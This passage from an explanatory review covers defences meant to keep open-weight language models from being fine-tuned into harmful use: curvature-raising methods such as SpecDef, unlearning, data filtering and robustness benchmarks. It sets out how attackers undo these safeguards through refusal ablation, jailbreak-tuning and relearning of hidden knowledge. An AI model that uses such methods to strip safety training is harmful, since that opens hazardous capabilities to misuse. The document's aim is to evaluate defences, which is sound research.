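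Learning rates that work in practice can be far above such bounds. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that learning rates 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than a worst-case bound still worked. The paper used evolution strategies, which estimate each update from random changes to the weights. These changes mostly miss the few sharpest directions, so gradient descent may not be able to exceed the bound by as much.

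### Raising curvature while keeping outputs fixed

A designer can raise the curvature of the loss without changing the model's output. For example, a model with two layers and one weight in each has the output u · v · x. The product uv is 1, and an attacker wants to make it 2. For the input x = 1, the attacker's loss is ½(uv − 2)². Wherever uv = 1, the Hessian of this loss has v² and u² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

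| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 100, v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input x | x | x |
| Largest singular value of the Hessian | 1 | 10,000 |
| Product uv after one step at η = 0.1 | 1.21 | about 1,001 |
| Product uv after one step at η = 0.0001 | 1.0002 | about 2 |

The two models give identical outputs, but training at the usual learning rate of 0.1 ruins the second. At a rate 1,000 times lower, the second model reaches the attacker's goal in one step. High curvature has changed which learning rates work, but it hasn't made training slow. Training becomes slow when other weights still need the normal rate, as y did in the earlier example, or when the required rate is so low that the updates have no numerical effect.

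SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues published in February 2026, does the same thing with matrices. It selects a few layers, usually five at random, and multiplies the 25 largest singular values of each weight matrix by a constant α. It then inserts a linear layer beside each matrix so that the pair computes what the original matrix did. The edit takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter open model. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, designed to "lock" a model against training on any task.

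The method rests on a theorem that links the Hessian to the weights. In common architectures, some blocks of the Hessian are a product ABC in which B is one of the model's weight matrices. If σ₁ denotes the largest singular value, then

σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

where σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C, and the cosines measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. Enlarging σ₁(B) therefore raises the curvature, unless a cosine is zero. In small test networks with σ₁(B) set to 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value 580. The proof assumes that the model still fits the new data poorly, which is reasonable at the start of fine-tuning but less so near the end.

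Rosati and colleagues suggest choosing α from the lowest learning rate at which a model still learns. If that rate is 10⁻⁶, an α of about a million should push the learning rate that SpecDef requires below the useful range. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one percentage point.

### Steps to relearn at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier defences by having 8-billion-parameter Llama models relearn hazardous biology. They added SpecDef to the model treated with ELM, an unlearning method. They trained each model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 0.60, when the model's perplexity (its error in predicting ordinary text) doubled, or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps, with final accuracy in brackets.

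| Model | Accuracy before | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.482 | 93 (0.607) | 30 (0.651) | 20 (0.629) | 10 (0.609) |
| ELM | 0.204 | 120 (0.607) | 33 (0.635) | 23 (0.621) | 20 (0.671) |
| RMU | 0.259 | 510 (0.558) | 40 (0.625) | 30 (0.634) | 23 (0.651) |
| Representation rerouting | 0.251 | 300 (0.595) | 33 (0.609) | 23 (0.610) | 23 (0.643) |
| RepNoise | 0.325 | 510 (0.468) | 40 (0.629) | 30 (0.627) | 33 (0.650) |
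| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 126 (0.609) | 66 (0.638) | 66 (0.618) |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 0.204 | 10 (0.195), collapsed | 10 (0.171), collapsed | 10 (0.191), collapsed | 10 (0.195), collapsed |

TAR gained less than two points of accuracy in 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but passed the target in about 66 steps at ten times that rate. The slower run alone is therefore as misleading here as it was for RMU. The lowest rate is also the least demanding test, because the researchers found that models failed to learn in 510 steps at any lower rate.

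TAR slows relearning somewhat. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it took about three times as many steps as the undefended model and twice as many as RMU, which started from a lower accuracy. At the highest learning rate, every earlier method in the full comparison passed the target. The slowest, a model trained on filtered data, took 126 steps on average.

The optimiser matters too. The main tests used AdamW, a standard optimiser. When Rosati and colleagues switched to AdaHessian, which estimates curvature as it trains, the RepNoise model reached an accuracy of 0.63 in about 65 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With AdamW at the same rate, it reached only 0.468 after 510 steps.

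SpecDef's step counts are low because the model collapsed within ten steps in every run, which ended the run. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, since an attacker wants a working model. The model relearned nothing, so SpecDef has no number of steps to relearn in this test, and ranking the table by step count would put the most effective defence last.

### When higher curvature doesn't slow training

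The lowest learning rate in these tests was suited to models without SpecDef. As the two-weight example shows, a rescaled model may learn at rates that are useless for an ordinary one. This happened in Rosati and colleagues' own experiments, where they fine-tuned an image generator to try to restore its ability to imitate Van Gogh, which its developers had removed.

With α at 10,000, SpecDef kept the style from returning at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above. At 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, the style came back about as fully as it did without SpecDef. Raising α to 100,000 extended the protection to 10⁻⁶, and raising it to one million extended it to 10⁻⁷. The language models collapsed at α = 10,000, but their test included no learning rates below 10⁻⁶, so that setting may protect them less well than the collapse suggests.

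A moderate increase in curvature can even speed training up. Optimisers like AdamW move each weight by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate, not on the size of the gradient. In the two-weight example, if each weight moves by 0.01 per step, training takes about 41 steps to reach the goal from u = v = 1, but one step from u = 100 and v = 0.01.

Rosati and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added SpecDef to a RepNoise model and fine-tuned it on harmful examples at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Without SpecDef, harmfulness was 0.098 after nearly 2,600 steps. With SpecDef's α at 1,000, it reached 0.705 in 40 steps and the model didn't collapse. With α at 100,000, every run collapsed and harmfulness was 0.024. A developer who raised curvature only partway could therefore release a model that scores better on the metric but is easier to attack than before.

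This happened partly because RepNoise doesn't seem to work through high curvature. Its weight matrices have singular values close to those of the original model, as do those of TAR, RMU and the other earlier defences the researchers examined. They suspect that these methods make the loss unusually flat for harmful data, and that sharpening the loss undoes this. The rapid drop in resistance supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

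#### Adding flatness to the target

Nguyen and colleagues make flatness part of the training target. They derive a lower bound on how far the loss must still be from its minimum after a given number of steps, which is more useful to a defender than a guarantee that training will eventually finish. The bound is higher when the condition number is large and the gradients met during fine-tuning are small. Their defence, BECON, therefore trains on

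L = (loss on refusals) + λ₁ · P + λ₂ · (smallest ‖g‖²) − λ₃ · (largest ‖g‖²)

P is the drop in harmful loss after one small simulated step, much like Booster's penalty. A low P means the loss is flat. Each g is the gradient on a small group of harmful examples. The smallest and largest squared lengths of these gradients serve as proxies for the Hessian's extreme singular values, which take too much computation to find for a language model.

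In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. BECON cut the share of harmful replies from 23.9% to 3.7%. Its flatness term alone cut the share to 10.4%, and its curvature terms alone cut it to 20.1%. The curvature terms were a weak target on their own but helped more when combined with the flatness term.

BECON's advantage also depended on the attacker's settings. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B only on harmful examples, the shares of harmful replies were:

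| Defence | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 28.5% | 42.6% | 56.1% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 10.2% | 13.0% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BECON | 1.1% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 47.9% | 54.5% |

BECON was clearly best at low learning rates, RepNoise was best at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the three were almost equal at 10⁻³. Longer training had a similar effect. With BECON, 1.0% of replies were harmful after five passes through the data, but after 100 passes the figure was between 52% and 56% for all three defences. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as the most robust overall but accept that it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. An attacker who can choose the training settings can make most replies from any of these models harmful.

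### A limit on protection through curvature

Rosati and colleagues also prove a two-part limit on their own approach. First, under the theorem's assumptions, the data and the activation functions can add only a bounded amount of curvature, so a defender who wants to raise curvature without limit must change the weight matrices.

The second part concerns what an informed attacker can do about it. If M is the largest singular value among the weight matrices, the attacker can reduce it to

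M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger, without changing its outputs. If M is one million, doubling the model's size brings it down to 1,000, and a model six times the original size brings it down to 10. A defender who squares M only doubles the size that the attacker needs, so raising the multiplier is an inefficient way to make the attack expensive.

The researchers measured the attack's overhead on SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model they had protected with SpecDef in nearly every layer. Restoring normal training took about four times as many parameters when α was 100,000, six times as many at one million and ten times as many at ten million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A single consumer graphics card can handle that. The same multiple would be much harder to handle for a large model,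 though a well-funded organisation could still afford it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers had enough compute to test the attack on only one altered layer, where it worked even with α at one billion.

The proof assumes a network that alternates weight matrices with activation functions, inputs of limited size, and activation functions that don't greatly amplify small changes. Rosati and colleagues argue that transformers meet these conditions closely enough, and that only a very unusual architecture would not. They also assume that the attacker has the weights, knows what kind of defence is in place and has the resources for the larger model.

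The theorem doesn't cover every way of resisting fine-tuning. The paper's main text applies it to any method that tries to maximise training time on harmful data, but according to an appendix, it doesn't rule out defences such as RepNoise, which seem to flatten the loss for particular data. The proof supports the appendix's narrower claim. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that remove the knowledge an attacker wants. It gives a model size that is sufficient, but doesn't show that the attacker needs one that large, and an attack that uses fewer resources might exist.

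Apple's *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* takes another approach, changing the model's architecture so that training needs more memory and standard fine-tuning is harder to optimise. In the paper's own tests, the defence withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked. It doesn't depend on curvature alone, so the theorem doesn't show that it must fail. Tests by other teams would be more convincing, because TAR's first results changed when others repeated the tests.

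### Accidental misuse and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety problems, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from security problems, where someone is. It is a safety problem if a company fine-tunes a model on harmless customer data and accidentally weakens its refusals, and a security problem if someone tries to remove those refusals to get help developing a weapon.

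The attacks that matter for safety are ordinary training runs with standard software and common settings. If all of those make the model collapse, the user will notice before releasing anything, so a test at common settings covers most of what could go wrong. In the earlier notation, M is close to R for this user. SpecDef also withstood three optimisers that take account of the loss's shape (Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon) once the multiplier was large enough. But even a well-meaning user may respond to a collapse by lowering the learning rate, so the multiplier has to be high enough to block those lower rates as well.

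For security, R includes the attack in the theorem. Even if the model collapses at every common setting, someone who knows about SpecDef and can afford a larger copy can still train it. The same test results cover most of what a careless user might do but leave out what an informed attacker would do.

SpecDef also has a serious drawback for safety, because it blocks harmless as well as harmful fine-tuning. Many people download open-weight models to adapt them. Rosati and colleagues hope that later methods can limit the effect to particular kinds of data. BECON comes closer to this, since its model still learned harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 93.5% on a sentiment test (93.9% without BECON) and 16.0% on maths problems (18.2% without BECON).

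SpecDef also does not protect against attacks that involve no training. It preserves the model's outputs and residual stream, so prefilling and ablation should work as well as before, however high the curvature is.

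## Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

If unlearning removed a model's hazardous knowledge, prefilling and ablation could not expose it. But a model that fails a test on hazardous biology may have lost the knowledge or may only be unable to retrieve it, and its answers can look the same either way.

### How RMU scrambles hazardous text

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published the questions on hazardous biology that most unlearning tests use, along with sets on cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive facts. Each has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

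The first version of the paper also proposed an unlearning method called CUT, which pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* replaced it with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which uses a random direction. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, set out its two losses. With h for the activation at one chosen layer and h₀ for the original model's activation there, RMU minimises

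L = ‖h − c · u‖² on hazardous text
  + α · ‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

where u is a random vector of length one, drawn once before training, and the constants c and α set the size of the target and the weight of the second term.

Suppose two hazardous questions have activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the target c · u is (60, 80). Once training has moved both close to the target, later layers receive nearly the same input for two questions that need different answers, so the model guesses or writes gibberish. The loss has no term for where the facts are stored. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, which leaves the weights in every other layer unchanged.

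In early tests, CUT appeared to remove hazardous knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations, but their accuracy was only slightly better than chance. GCG's prompt search extracted hazardous answers from the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The Center for AI Safety wrote on its page for *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

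Neither the probes nor GCG could establish that the knowledge was removed. A probe reads activations, and this kind of training scrambles activations on hazardous text, so a failed probe mostly confirms that the training target was met. The weights can still hold facts that the scrambled activations don't reveal. Noise in the residual stream disrupts GCG's search, so its failure could resemble the obfuscated gradients that misled researchers working on image classifiers.

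### Recovering answers without teaching them

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B with attacks that could teach it little or no hazardous knowledge. They compared it with versions trained with NPO, an unlearning method that makes hazardous answers less likely than in the original model, and DPO, a standard safety-training method used here to teach the model to prefer refusals on the same topics. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

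| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answer read from the activations, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| One direction removed at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Selected weights deleted | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 passages without hazardous content | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

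Ablating one direction per layer restored all the accuracy lost to the unlearning method RMU, without any training. Each direction was the difference between the original and unlearned models' mean outputs at that layer on hazardous text. Those averages could hardly contain the answers to 1,273 test questions, so the answers must have been in the weights. Deleting weights also recovered much of the accuracy, and for RMU the researchers deleted only 0.9% of them.

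In the second and third rows, RMU looked best when the researchers tried to read answers from the activations, but was the easiest to reverse when they removed directions. A developer who chose among these models by how little the activations revealed would have picked the one whose knowledge was easiest to recover. RMU's training had directly lowered the measured quantity without removing the knowledge, which is the causal Goodhart effect described earlier.

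NPO withstood these attacks better, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, so general damage to the model may explain some of the resistance. Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate what an attacker gains. With the optimised text in place, the RMU model could converse again, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

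Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked for written answers instead. They fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs about topics related to 15 of the biology and cybersecurity questions, after checking that the text didn't directly answer any test question. A judge then rated replies to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. NPO reduced the score to 1, and relearning brought it back to 5.08. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on hazardous text while lowering it on ordinary text, reduced the score to 1.09, and relearning brought it back to 5.2.

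A smaller experiment suggests how harmless text can have this effect. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then trained it until it no longer produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model produced "Mark" again in every test after 17 steps, but when it had appeared once, the model never did. Unlearning had made each word less likely without breaking the association between them.

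Shared subject matter may not be the main cause of relearning in larger cases. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that topical relevance plays a limited role and points to shared syntax. Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences effectively, so the type of question affected how thorough the unlearning seemed.

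### Testing facts that the attacker never supplied

A basic weakness of relearning experiments is that the fine-tuning may teach the knowledge again. If accuracy returns after 30 steps on hazardous text, researchers can't conclude that the knowledge was hidden without knowing how many steps a model that never had it would take. Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which could make successful unlearning look like failure.

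Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by testing facts that the fine-tuning never covers:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of different events in the 20th century.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

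Relearning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 gives the model no information about the year of an unrelated treaty. If the treaty's date also comes back, the weights must still have held it. The attacker can also train for as long as they like without showing the model the test answers. A defence that only slows fine-tuning therefore has less of an advantage on this test than on one that counts fine-tuning steps.

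The formal standard is stricter than the test. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the answer as removed only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. At zero, someone with the unlearned weights could guess the answer no better than someone without them.

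They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama-3-8B, using historical dates, general-knowledge subjects and a version of the hazardous-knowledge questions with overlapping items removed. Each run fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested 157 others. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both models fine-tuned on the same facts and tested on the held-out ones. For knowledge from pretraining, every method that largely preserved other abilities had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Guessing contributes to this ratio. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no relevant knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. But 88% is far above that.

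Two controls support the method. In the first, fine-tuning a model on some invented birthdays raised its accuracy on others it had never seen to at most 31.2%, so the training birthdays revealed little about the test set. In the second, the researchers deliberately hid birthdays in a model by training them into the first half of its layers, then freezing those layers and applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of the birthdays returned it to 83% on the rest.

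Results differed for ordinary unlearning of birthdays, where gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, though RMU's was still high. Facts added by a short round of fine-tuning may be much easier to erase than facts from pretraining. Unlearning benchmarks that first teach a model fictional facts could therefore make methods look better than they would on real hazardous knowledge.

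A low recovery rate wouldn't prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some might not expose the others. The design also needs independent facts, so it can't test a skill such as programming, where practising one part helps with the rest.

### What later unlearning methods achieved

In a wider comparison, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B and tried 11 attacks on each resulting model (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). The table shows six of the methods, with the best attack of each type and a conversation score out of 10.

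| Model | Accuracy before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

ELM had the lowest accuracy before the attacks, but they raised it to the original model's level. All the fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer. Some used biology papers and could have taught the model something, but a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and that is very little training for learning the subject. TAR resisted most of the attacks, but it was again badly damaged and could barely hold a conversation.

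More recent methods improve scores on the standard questions, but there is less evidence that they remove the knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) proposes a method that was tested on an 8-billion-parameter and a 34-billion-parameter model. It gave lower accuracy than RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. Models trained with RMU had already scored near chance while keeping the knowledge, so lower accuracy is weak evidence of better removal. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* classes RMU as robust based on tests with prompts, output probabilities and probes, but these tests did not expose the knowledge that Łucki and colleagues recovered.

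Suppression can also leave understanding intact. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026), researchers switched off one French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3, and the model stopped writing French but could still understand it. Hidden knowledge isn't always blocked by an ordinary refusal, either. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* examined six unlearning methods and found a clean refusal direction in only one model, so failing to find one doesn't mean the knowledge is gone.

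Training a new model is a more plausible route. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a student model to imitate another model's behaviour. The student would have no obvious way to learn knowledge that the original model has but never expresses. The evidence comes from models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, so the method is a proof of concept rather than a tested safeguard for large models.

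### Models that never read the material

Developers can also leave hazardous text out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same architecture but differed in how their training data was filtered.

The stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker version used a text classifier in the final stage to restore documents that contained the terms but seemed harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and no loss function in the pipeline used activations, refusal directions or curvature.

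O'Brien and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the biology test. A model that knows no biology can score 46% on the original questions, well above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A second test of 1,076 questions scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breakers were about equally effective, with circuit breakers slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the second test. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on two passes through a collection of hazardous-biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Some runs updated all the weights and others trained only an adapter. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as the safeguards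 added after training, which included circuit breakers combined with latent adversarial training.

The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but left the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology unchanged.

The fine-tuning attack still takes little compute, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more. All the runs used the same learning rate, so better tuning might shorten the attack. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

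### Whether missing knowledge explains the durability

The Wikipedia result is what one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover. As with RepNoise, harmless text can restore only knowledge that is still in the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues got stronger evidence from an open-book test, for which they wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. Filtered models answered well, so they could read and use hazardous biology when given it. Their failures without the passage are therefore better explained by missing facts than by damage to how they process the subject. Circuit-breaker models answered poorly even with the passage, as expected from a defence that disrupts processing.

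This comparison suggests that the durability comes mainly from the absence of the knowledge, but it doesn't fully isolate that cause. The filters also removed harmless documents that contained the listed terms, and a model trained on less background material might learn the subject more slowly even if it retained some hazardous facts. One attack on the activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general test-taking tricks, because it failed when the models couldn't see the options. Some hidden knowledge could also have contributed to the attack's success.

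The filtered models supply the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from relearning tests. They show roughly how long a model takes to learn hazardous biology when it starts without most of it. If an unlearned model with the same architecture relearned just as slowly under the same attack, that would be much stronger evidence that it had lost the knowledge. The models in Che and colleagues' study recovered within 16 steps, but the two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different base models and attacks.

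Filtering isn't entirely free of Goodhart effects. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from the papers behind the WMDP biology questions, so the filter fits the topics in the test. Hazardous knowledge outside those topics could have stayed in the training data without affecting the score. The benchmark was also unreliable when they added false documents about biological threats to the training data. This often raised filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions.

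### What filtering cannot protect

Filtering gives little protection if the attacker can find the information and put it in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could read a hazardous paper and explain it. Adding circuit breakers helped in the open-book test, where each question comes with the relevant passage, and the combination also resisted attacks on the activations better than filtering alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test.

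It also does little for requests that need no rare knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's dangerous capability as

accuracy on hazardous questions × rate of compliance with harmful requests

If accuracy is 70% and compliance is 5%, their product is 3.5%. Removing the refusals might raise compliance to 95% and the product to 66.5%. If filtering had cut accuracy to 30%, removing the refusals would raise the product to only 28.5%, and part of that would come from lucky guesses. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests on Llama and Qwen models, the increase from removing refusals grew with model size, because larger models had more knowledge that was hidden by refusals.

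Filtering lowers the first factor only where developers can separate the dangerous knowledge from everything else. A model that can write a persuasive business email can also write a fraudulent one, and a model that can find software bugs can help attackers as well as defenders. Removing these skills would ruin the model for ordinary use, so only the second factor can fall, and the developer again depends on refusals that an attacker may be able to ablate or train away.

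Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text may weaken refusal. O'Brien and colleagues review two studies in which models trained on filtered data, then given ordinary safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. In their own tests on one of these model families, filtering didn't consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can show without specialised knowledge. A model may also need some understanding of harmful behaviour to recognise requests it should refuse.

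## Tests that separate real robustness from a fitted score

Developers who depend on trained refusals need to know how long the refusals will withstand attempts to remove them, and published figures have been a poor guide. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the gap described earlier between the thousands of steps of resistance that designers claim and the several hundred that other teams measure. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put actual resistance lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

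The gap comes partly from units, because the review counts the designers' claims in examples, while the outside results are in steps. Each step processes a batch of examples, so 500 steps with batches of eight cover 4,000 examples. A claim of a few thousand examples could therefore agree with an outside result of several hundred steps. But some of the gap is real, because TAR's designers had to cut their own claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

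### Attacks of a kind absent from training

*CHASE* (2026), a study of training models against automated attackers, measured how little protection can carry over from one attack to another. The researchers trained one model on prompts written by PAIR and another on prompts from an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. They then attacked both with PAIR and with AutoDAN, another automated method of writing jailbreaks. The table gives harm scores, with the average and worst case calculated from them.

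| Attack | Undefended | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on the learned attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.629 | 0.080 | 0.451 |
| AutoDAN | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.304 |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.310 | 0.378 |
| Worst | 0.629 | 0.539 | 0.451 |

Training on PAIR's prompts cut harm by 87% under PAIR but only 13% under AutoDAN. That model still has the better average, although an attacker who can choose between the two methods would do more harm with it.

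*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* reports the same problem with three families of attack. When a model was hardened against one family, attacks from the others still succeeded at least 10% of the time. Training on several families at once didn't fully solve the problem. The researchers also varied the share of harmless examples in the training mix and checked whether each model was safe on direct requests, whether it refused harmless ones, and whether it was robust across attack families. No mix passed all three checks. For two of the three possible pairs of checks, a model that wasn't robust would have passed both.

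Those defences train on prompts and don't use depth metrics, but the same thing can happen with internal targets. Brugere and colleagues searched 100 configurations of representation rerouting on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring each on ordinary ability and on harm under two attacks, ACE and prefilling. One of the top three configurations reduced harm from 0.576 to 0.018 under ACE and from 0.101 to 0.013 under prefilling. Harm was also low under two attacks left out of the scoring, at 0.031 under SOM and 0.011 under Heretic. But under plain difference-in-means ablation, harm was 0.824, slightly above the undefended model's 0.801.

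This was a single training run, but it shows that a defence can pass some held-out tests and fail another. A developer who had held out only SOM and Heretic would have had good reason to think the defence was broad, but the simplest of the five attacks would still have removed it.

### TamperBench

Even a familiar attack can be a weak test if nobody tunes it, as the tests of SEAM and TAR showed. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make tuning a routine part of testing.

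They tested 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose designers had added a defence and released the weights. These used ReFAT, representation rerouting, LAT, TAR and CRL, a method related to rerouting that trains the model to give harmful prompts similar activations.

There were nine attacks:

- Two fine-tune on harmless text, as a careless user might. One updates all the weights and the other trains a small adapter.
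- Two do the same with harmful examples.
- One fine-tunes on harmful examples translated into French.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak phrase to the harmful examples so that the model learns to respond to it.
- One searches for damaging input embeddings and leaves the weights alone.

For each fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials, varying the learning rate, the prompt format and the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024). They kept the most harmful result among those within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. The embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much computation, so they ran it at fixed settings.

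Worst-case harm exceeded 0.74 for every model. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with mean harm of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning came close at 0.82. Larger models seem no safer. In shorter searches with harmful adapter training, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

Of the five released defences, only TAR clearly lowered worst-case harm, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. Part of the reduction came from refusals that survived the attacks. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any attack, TAR had lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to about 0.18, where guessing among the ten options would score about 0.10. The model often failed to give an answer letter, but a more lenient grader raised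 its score only to 0.24, so most of the loss came from wrong answers.

The 10% limit doesn't detect this damage because it compares the attacked model with the defended one, not the original. It rules out attacks that break the model, but detecting a defence that does so requires a separate check.

None of TamperBench's nine attacks ablates the refusal direction, so the benchmark didn't test ReFAT against the attack that ReFAT simulates in training. ReFAT's failure on the benchmark shows that its protection doesn't extend to fine-tuning, and its designers hadn't claimed that it would.

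Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences themselves on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in most cases using the original papers' settings. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered average harm under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09, and attackers could still raise average harm to at least 0.70.

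### Tuning a defence to one weak attack

Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also measured what they can achieve when tuned for one. The weak attack trained an adapter for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. The experiment had three stages:

1. Search 40 settings of the weak attack on the undefended model and keep the most harmful.
2. Search for the defence settings that do best against that one attack.
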